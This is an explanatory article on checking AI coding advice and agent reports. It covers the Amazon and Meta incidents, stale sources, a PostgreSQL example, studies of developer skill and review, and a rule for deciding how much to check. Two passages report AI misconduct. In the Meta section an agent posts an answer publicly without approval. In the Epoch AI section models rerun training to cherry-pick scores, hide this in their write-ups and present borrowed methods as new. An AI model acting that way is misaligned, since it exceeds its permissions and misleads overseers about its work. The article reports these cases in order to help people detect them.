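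Participants got through an average of five questions in 20 minutes, with two answers per question, or about two minutes per answer. People who get a wrong answer at work may have more or less time than that.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, so these error rates don't apply to current ones. *CodeSimpleQA* (2025) tested newer models on factual questions from 21 areas of computing. OpenAI's o3 scored 62.1 on average, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.4 and GPT-4o scored 50.7. Their developers have since replaced all three, and current models would probably score higher.

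### Citations that do not support the claim

Stack Overflow later also justified its ban by saying that AI can't reliably cite sources, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. Many AI tools now search the web or a company's files and attach links to their answers. But a link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim, as *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes, citing work by Onweller and colleagues.

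Researchers commonly score citations by recall, the share of statements that the cited pages support, and precision, the share of citations that contribute some support. Suppose a model's answer to a question about a database contains ten statements and twelve links. If the linked pages support eight of the statements, recall is 80%. If three links lead to unrelated pages and the other nine contribute support, precision is 75%. Small models built to compare statements with cited pages do so about as well as large ones and cost much less, so a company could check every answer this way.

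*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) presents a method for finding where such mistakes arise. In some research systems, one agent might search, another take notes and a third write the report. The method compares each agent's output with its input. The output should contain nothing that the input doesn't support, and each statement should keep its original citations.

The method assumes that the input is faithful to its sources. That is reasonable for working out which agent made a mistake, but an agent could pass the test by correctly summarising a page that has been out of date for two years. Recall and precision don't reveal this either, because they only measure whether the page supports the statement.

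### Amazon: advice from an outdated wiki

In early March 2026, some Amazon customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon attributed the outage to a software deployment.

The Financial Times then reported on a March 10 meeting where Amazon's retail technology teams were to review several recent outages. Internal documents cited by the newspaper described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single failure affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who runs the meeting, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

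Amazon rejected much of this in a public statement. It wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but that other media kept repeating them.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document for the meeting, and that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted from the later one. Roytburg also reports that CNBC had obtained internal documents in which Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

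| Question | Press accounts of the internal documents | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents involved AI? | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 | One |
| Did AI-written code cause any of them? | Some outages resulted from AI coding features, according to the first reports | No |
| Do AI-assisted changes need a senior engineer's approval? | Yes, if a junior or mid-level engineer makes them | No |
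| What did Amazon change afterwards? | It planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | It fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance |

Part of this disagreement is about words. If an engineer asks an AI tool for advice and then changes a setting by hand, the change is AI-assisted but involves no AI-written code. The incident Amazon confirms could fit both descriptions. The disagreement over the number of incidents is about facts, and outsiders can't settle it without the documents. The deleted line doesn't settle it either, since somebody may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

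Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* also mentions the approval rule, but relies on the Financial Times for it, so it isn't independent evidence of the rule. CNBC had its own documents, which support the general point that Amazon wanted more caution, but the passages that Roytburg quotes from CNBC don't mention the approval rule.

It is also unclear how much damage the advice did. Roytburg's headline connects it to the crash of the retail website, but Amazon doesn't say in its statement which outage the advice contributed to, and describes the outages as unrelated and of varying severity. The six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out may have had nothing to do with the wiki.

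Amazon describes the cause of the incident as "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Limiting how far an error can spread reduces the damage from bad advice of any origin. But the engineer made the error by following the advice, so checking the advice first might have prevented the outage even without changes to the systems.

The word "inferred" in Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the wiki page contained a false statement or the tool drew a conclusion that the page didn't support. An engineer who read the page could have caught an unsupported conclusion, and the date of the last edit might have revealed an outdated statement.

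### Meta: an answer that skipped its first reader

The Information first reported the incident at Meta, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

The agent should have shown the answer only to the engineer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). An employee acted on the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest level. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the employee who acted on the advice was the one who had asked the question. ITPro's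 *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted over two hours.

Meta told reporters that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company also had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Both statements could be true even if the data was open, as reported. Their reassurance depends on how completely Meta logs access to its data, since unlogged access might leave no evidence.

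Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, also said that the agent had only posted an answer, and that a person could have given the same bad advice. The Verge noted that a person might have tested the advice further before sharing it. A colleague who answers on a forum can also explain how they know the answer, and risks their reputation if it is wrong. These things help the reader judge the answer, though they don't guarantee that it is right.

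Because the agent posted the answer directly, the engineer also had no chance to read it first and drop it, correct it or add a warning. We don't know whether the engineer would have noticed the mistake. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, has tested a system that requires this kind of review. According to DevClass, its Answer Assistant hides AI-generated answers until experienced users have verified and edited them.

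Clayton put the responsibility on the engineer who acted on the answer, saying the company would have avoided the incident if that engineer had "known better, or did other checks". The employee knew the answer came from a bot, since a note at the bottom identified it as automated and the employee's reply showed that they understood this. The note didn't help, because it showed that a bot had written the answer but not what the advice was based on or whether anyone had tried it.

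In the ITPro article, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says the agent needed no special access to cause the breach and "just needed a human to trust its output". Limiting an agent's permissions would not alone protect a company from this, because the employee already had permission to make the change.

### How a claim loses its date and its conditions

Outdated sources were a problem long before language models. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that only 20.5% of the obsolete answers it examined ever received an update, and that 58.4% were probably already obsolete when first posted. A recent date on a page is therefore only weak evidence that its content is current.

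On Stack Overflow, readers can at least see the date of an answer and the comments below it, where somebody may have written that the method no longer works. A model's summary often leaves these out. Suppose that a company's wiki contains this sentence, last edited in 2023:

> In the Dublin data centre, you can restart the cache servers in any order.

A model's answer to a question about restarts may state that the order doesn't matter and leave out that the source was about Dublin in 2023. The engineer who asked then tells a colleague in Singapore that restarting the servers is safe. The colleague has no reason to suspect that this comes from another site and an earlier year. The advice may be wrong for Singapore, even though everyone repeated more or less what they read.

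The problem gets worse if the colleague adds "cache servers: safe to restart in any order" to the Singapore team's instructions. The claim then has a new date and a human author, and the next model that searches the wiki will find what look like two independent sources. Both pages come from one sentence about Dublin, so the second adds no evidence.

An answer based on a source is right only if several things hold at once. The page was correct when somebody wrote it, it is still correct, it applies to this system, and the model summarised it properly. If each of these holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold only 0.95^4 ≈ 81% of the time. So almost one answer in five could be unreliable even though each step looks dependable. (The 95% is an illustration, and the real figures probably vary a lot between a public manual and a neglected wiki.)

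### Tracing an answer back to its source

Suppose an online shop wants to add a column to its orders table in a PostgreSQL database. A developer asks the company's AI tool whether it is safe to do this during the day. The tool answers that PostgreSQL adds columns instantly, so customers won't notice, and links to a wiki page called "Changing tables".

While PostgreSQL adds the column, no other program can read the table or write to it. If that takes a few milliseconds, nobody will notice, but if it takes ten minutes, the shop stops taking orders. The developer can trace the answer in five steps:

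1. **Open the source.** If the tool gave no link, or the page doesn't exist, the answer is only a guess until the developer finds a source independently. Here the page exists.
2. **Check that it says this.** The developer looks for the sentence that supports the answer. According to the page, PostgreSQL adds a column instantly if it has a fixed default value, such as "new" for every order. But the developer wants to give every existing order its own random reference number. The tool left out the condition.
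3. **Check its date and version.** Somebody last edited the page in 2019, when the company used PostgreSQL 11. The developer opens the official manual for the version in use today and finds that the rule still holds. If PostgreSQL has to compute a new value for each row, it rewrites the whole table.
4. **Check that it applies to this system.** Running `SHOW server_version;` on the server that holds the orders prints its version. Versions before 11 rewrite the table even for a fixed default, so an old server that nobody upgraded would behave differently. The wiki page also calls daytime changes harmless because only a nightly report uses the table. No manual can confirm this, so the developer searches the company's code for the table's name and finds that the checkout page now uses it too.
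5. **Try the step where it can be undone.** A small table on a test server with the same version is enough to see whether PostgreSQL rewrites it.

PostgreSQL keeps a table's rows in a file and assigns a new file number when it rewrites the table. The test therefore prints the number before and after each change:

```sql
CREATE TABLE probe AS SELECT generate_series(1, 1000) AS id;
SELECT pg_relation_filenode('probe');

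ALTER TABLE probe ADD COLUMN status text DEFAULT 'new';
SELECT pg_relation_filenode('probe');  -- same number

ALTER TABLE probe ADD COLUMN ref uuid DEFAULT gen_random_uuid();
SELECT pg_relation_filenode('probe');  -- different number

DROP TABLE probe;
```

The number stays the same after the first new column and changes after the second, so the developer's plan would rewrite the orders table. (The random function is built into PostgreSQL from version 13.) To find out how long the rewrite would take, the developer can restore a backup of the real table on the test server and time the change there. A safer plan is to add the column without a default, which is quick, and then fill in the old orders a few thousand at a time.

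The fifth step can expose mistakes that the developer missed in the others, but only as far as the test server resembles the real one. The test would reveal the rewrite, but because no customers use the test server, the developer would learn only in the fourth step that the checkout page needs the table.

The incident at Meta suggests that being able to undo a change is less useful when the advice is about who may see what, because restoring the old permissions doesn't help if somebody has already copied the data. The trial should therefore use made-up records and at least two test accounts, one that should gain access and one that shouldn't. People tend to stop once the first account works, but the second is the one that would reveal an exposure, so the developer should also log in with it and confirm that the system still refuses access to the records.

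Steps 1 and 2 usually take a minute. A company can speed up step 3 by making its AI tool show the exact sentence it relied on and the date the page was last edited. Pages that describe the company's own systems also need a named owner, so readers know whom to ask.

The full procedure is too much work for harmless questions. A developer who wants to know which menu contains a setting can just look. The procedure makes sense when the step affects other people or is hard to reverse. In those cases, the person about to act has the last chance to check, even if someone else should have checked earlier.

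### When the source is the agent's own experiment

Agents also run experiments and report the results, such as that a change makes a program faster. The developer has to check such a claim against the record of what the agent did, because there is no page to look it up on. A claim that the tests passed is simple to check this way. A research result is harder because the report can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

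Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe such a case from the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, without internet access. Each model had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

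Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. Adjusting for the slowdown and for work outside the task reduces the figure to 15%. Both write-ups made the results look better than they were.

The models had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Their logs show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented methods based on existing work as if they were new.

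Picking the best run can make a useless method look effective, even if every number in the report is accurate. If the method's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16σ above the mean, the best of ten 1.54σ and the best of twenty 1.87σ.

The same thing can happen in ordinary programming. Suppose that an agent reports that its change makes a search function 8% faster, and that the running time normally varies with a standard deviation of 5%. If the agent timed the old version once and the new one ten times, and reported the best result, a change that does nothing would look about 7.7% faster on average. A developer can check the claim as follows:

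1. Count the runs in the log, including those that the summary leaves out.
2. Run the old and the new version the same number of times, say twenty each, and alternate between them so that other work on the machine affects both equally.
3. Compare the medians, not the best times.
4. Take out the part that supposedly made the difference and measure again. If the program is just as fast without it, the explanation is wrong even if the speed-up is real.

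The fourth step would also have helped with Fable 5.1, a newer model that Epoch AI tested. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main new idea, but that change contributed little to its score. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably seen in training. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the log showed it had searched the code for that name.

Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate and how much was confusion, and they tested only a few models on a single task. But OpenAI, in documentation for GPT-5.6 quoted by R&D World, acknowledges similar cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

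Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result themselves, which cancels part of the benefit of handing research to an agent. Before the agent starts, a developer can reduce this work by writing the script that measures the result, making it save every run to a file the agent can't edit, and setting the number of runs. The developer can then compare the agent's report with a complete record.

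## Whether developers check, and whether they can

Most of the checks described so far require some knowledge of the software. A developer who doubts that a race condition explains the missing thumbnails has to think of another possible cause, and one who tests a web request has to know what the correct result is. People usually gain this knowledge by writing and fixing code, which they do less of when a model does it for them.

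In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning in a randomized trial with 52 developers. All wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had coded for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

Each developer had up to 35 minutes to write first a timer that keeps printing while other functions run, then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half of them also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Afterwards, they all took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without AI.

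The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the group with AI about 70% of the time. The group with AI finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

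The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible reason for the gap is that developers without AI had more practice with errors. The median developer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Developers can learn an important rule of the library from some of these errors. For example, if `await` is missing before `trio.sleep(1)`, the call does nothing and Python prints a warning. Someone who has made this mistake is more likely to notice a missing `await` in a model's code.

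### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the developers who had the assistant into six groups.

| What the developer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
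| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Developers who had the assistant find their errors or confirm that their code was right scored lowest and were the slowest. Those who asked only about concepts ran into many errors too, but fixed them on their own. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores.

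These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Only their assignment to one half of the trial or the other was random. Those who understood Trio least may have needed the most help with debugging, so their low scores don't show that asking for help harmed them.

The trial lasted about an hour, covered one library, and measured what people remembered immediately afterwards. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needs it for a job. The trial also doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave the developer less to do, but they didn't test this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer groups of learners practise differently, in a way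 consistent with greater use of AI, but it can't establish that AI caused the change.

Still, the result raises the concern that developers who let a model do the work may find it harder to judge its next answer, especially when the answer is a diagnosis. Thinking of a second cause for a crash takes much more expertise than looking up whether a package exists. Access to tools doesn't fully make up for missing knowledge. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, people could search the web and run code but still missed 39% of the wrong answers.

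### What developers say they do

Many developers say their trust in AI output depends on whether they can check it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of 14,304 people said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 87% now have some level of trust, up from 31% in 2025, but the answer options changed between the two surveys, so the figures aren't comparable.

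Developers also seem to use AI less where mistakes do more harm. Stack Overflow found that 61% of those who develop with AI use it for debugging, while 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on. This may be partly because fewer developers work on production systems at all.

About 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the share who use agents at work every day rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller survey in April 2026. But only 1% of respondents in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) relied on AI alone, and 58% used it alongside technical documentation.

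How many developers say they check AI-generated code depends heavily on the question. About 45% of the professionals in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) said they always check it before using it. When *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) asked 116 people whether they thoroughly read every line before running it, only 25% said yes. All but one of the 116 had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 76% had received confident answers that were out of date.

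Developers can also check code in ways that reveal little. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 researchers' descriptions of their own checks. The most common check, at 53%, was running the code to see whether it produced an error. Only 23% mentioned examining the output, and 19% mentioned reading the code. The call for unpaid orders that also returned the paid ones would have passed the most common check.

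*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 63% of developers compare an agent's code with the requirements and 56% look at the diff, the list of changed lines. Only 38% rely on automated tests. More than two thirds agreed that reading code line by line can't keep up with what agents produce.

Sonar (2026), which sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 people and describes a "verification bottleneck". Sonar has a commercial interest in finding a bottleneck, but the answers about line-by-line reading also suggest one.

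### What logs and repositories show

People don't always do what they report or what they are told. Shen and Tamkin had to run four pilot studies before the main trial, partly because participants who weren't allowed to use AI used it anyway. In the first pilot, 35% of that group used it, and in the second, about 25% still did despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform that let them record the screen.

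Developers often oversee an agent by reading its account of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described relying on outputs, explanations and summaries of changes. It also cites an experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which a participant relied on a code comment that described something the code didn't do. In the survey about agents, only 20% said they log or audit an agent's actions.

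Such logs can show gaps that a summary leaves out. *Soei* (2026) covers 893 episodes of everyday work in which an agent changed code. In about one in four, the agent handed back control without running any check after its last edit. The developers may have tested the code afterwards, so the share of changes that nobody checked may be lower. Only 4.5% of the checks that agents ran were formal tests, and running the changed program was much more common.

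The order of events in the log matters. If an agent tidies up one more function after the tests pass, that edit is untested. A developer can find the last edit in the log and check for a later test run. If there is none, they should run the tests again.

Code review leaves better records than private checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers more than 2,000 public repositories of AI projects. According to this 2026 study, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from a few people who open many pull requests.

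*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a larger problem in other open-source projects, where most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. One would expect reviewers to check outsiders' changes more carefully, because outsiders are less likely to notice when a model misunderstands the code.

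Familiarity also affects when developers look for outside evidence. In the small study *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), developers were more willing to trust suggestions when a task was very familiar or very unfamiliar. They looked for confirmation mainly when they knew the subject but weren't fluent in it. Trust is reasonable on familiar tasks, because developers can spot mistakes quickly, but it is risky on unfamiliar ones, where an outside source is most useful.

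### The load on maintainers

Maintainers have to deal with whatever contributors leave unchecked. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results of a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Maintainers estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they receive are low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors.

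Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers rank burnout as their main concern, while maintainers of smaller projects still worry most about code quality. The estimates call for some caution because the category "low quality or AI-generated" includes both careless patches and good AI-written ones.

Contributors described themselves more favourably. Six in ten said they review AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the maintainers, since a few careless people can send a large share of the pull requests. Careful contributors may also be more likely to answer a survey about open source.

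About a quarter of maintainers have no check for AI-assisted code, while three in four use AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. These tools can save time, but a person still has to decide what to accept. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery say that contributions may get better as models improve, but that people will still have to assess the larger volume. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, notes that many open-source projects have no reliable income to pay for that work.

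### Twice as many pull requests, but no larger share of reverts

One software company's experience suggests that less human review need not cause obvious damage. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

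The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 by the end, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

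Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers would probably have reverted more of these changes if many had visibly broken something. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

A stable share can still mean more failures in total. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage level of April 2026, reverts per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8. The share of reverts would then fall by about a fifth, but the company would have 40% more of them to handle.

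More importantly, many false model claims would never lead to a revert:

- **A wrong diagnosis with a working fix.** The lock around the whole thumbnail function stops the failures, so nobody has a reason to remove it. If a colleague later narrows the lock and the failures return, the team may revert that change and leave the false explanation in place.
- **A misunderstood API that raises no error.** The shop might send payment reminders to customers who have already paid. When someone notices a month later, the natural repair is to replace `data` with `params` in a new pull request, which counts as a bug fix and falls outside the two-week window.
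- **Bad advice about a live system.** An engineer who changes a setting by hand on a model's advice may not open a pull request at all.

A call to a function that doesn't exist may not lead to a revert, because tests usually catch it before anyone merges the code. Reverts mostly reveal mistakes that pass the tests, soon cause visible problems, and are easy to trace to one change.

Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. A company with access to its own incident records could learn more by tracing each incident back to the change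 that caused it, even if that change is old.

### How much to check

One position is that developers should check every claim a model makes. A wrong answer often reads like a right one, so a developer who checks only suspicious answers will miss many errors. Checking also gives developers practice. A participant in one of the studies above said, "I always need to double-check what ChatGPT gives me."

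The opposing view is that the effort spent on checking should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that requiring tests for every output creates unwarranted work in many interactions. A developer who asks for a throwaway script to rename some copied photos can check the result by looking at the folder.

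A simple calculation makes the second position more precise. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false, *q* the probability that the check would reveal this, *L* the loss from acting on a false claim, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

p × q × L > c

Suppose the advice that adding a column to the orders table is instant has a 5% chance of being wrong, a test on a spare server would reveal the mistake nine times out of ten, and an outage would waste 40 hours of work. The test then saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 40 = 1.8 hours on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes 15 minutes. If the question is which menu contains a setting, a wrong answer wastes perhaps a minute, so a separate check isn't worthwhile.

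The developer has to count everyone's losses in *L*, including strangers'. A false bug report does its sender almost no harm, but it may take a maintainer three hours to refute. If half of such reports are false and writing a reproducer would expose 80% of the false ones, each reproducer saves the maintainer 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2 hours on average. By this reasoning, Rust's rule that contributors must verify every bug they report makes sense even for people who think that checking everything is excessive.

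The loss also depends on how soon somebody would notice the mistake. Replacing `data` with `params` takes a minute, but if nobody notices the mistake for a month, a month of wrong payment reminders will already have gone out. A wrong colour on an internal page is just as easy to fix and does much less harm, because the first person to open the page will see it. Being able to roll back a change is therefore a good reason to skip a check only if the mistake would be obvious.

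The weakness of this approach is that developers have to guess the numbers. Someone who doesn't know a system well may not realise how much depends on a setting, and will then underestimate *L*. A short question to a colleague who runs the system can correct this.

To estimate *p*, a team can check a random sample of the answers it would normally accept. If 60 answers of the same kind are all right, the error rate is probably below 5%, by the calculation used for clean test runs. The estimate applies only to similar questions and to the model that answered them, so the team should repeat the check after switching models.

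The sample would also give developers practice at checking, which the formula doesn't account for. If they check only when the stakes are high, they get little practice, and *q* may fall just when they need it most. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest, but don't prove, that developers learn more from the sample if they try to explain the answer or find the error themselves before asking the model.

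He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer review. A company could, for example, automatically accept corrections to internal help pages but require a person to review any change that affects payments or permissions. Reviewers can then spend their time on changes where mistakes would be expensive or hard to notice, instead of silently approving whatever is next in the queue.
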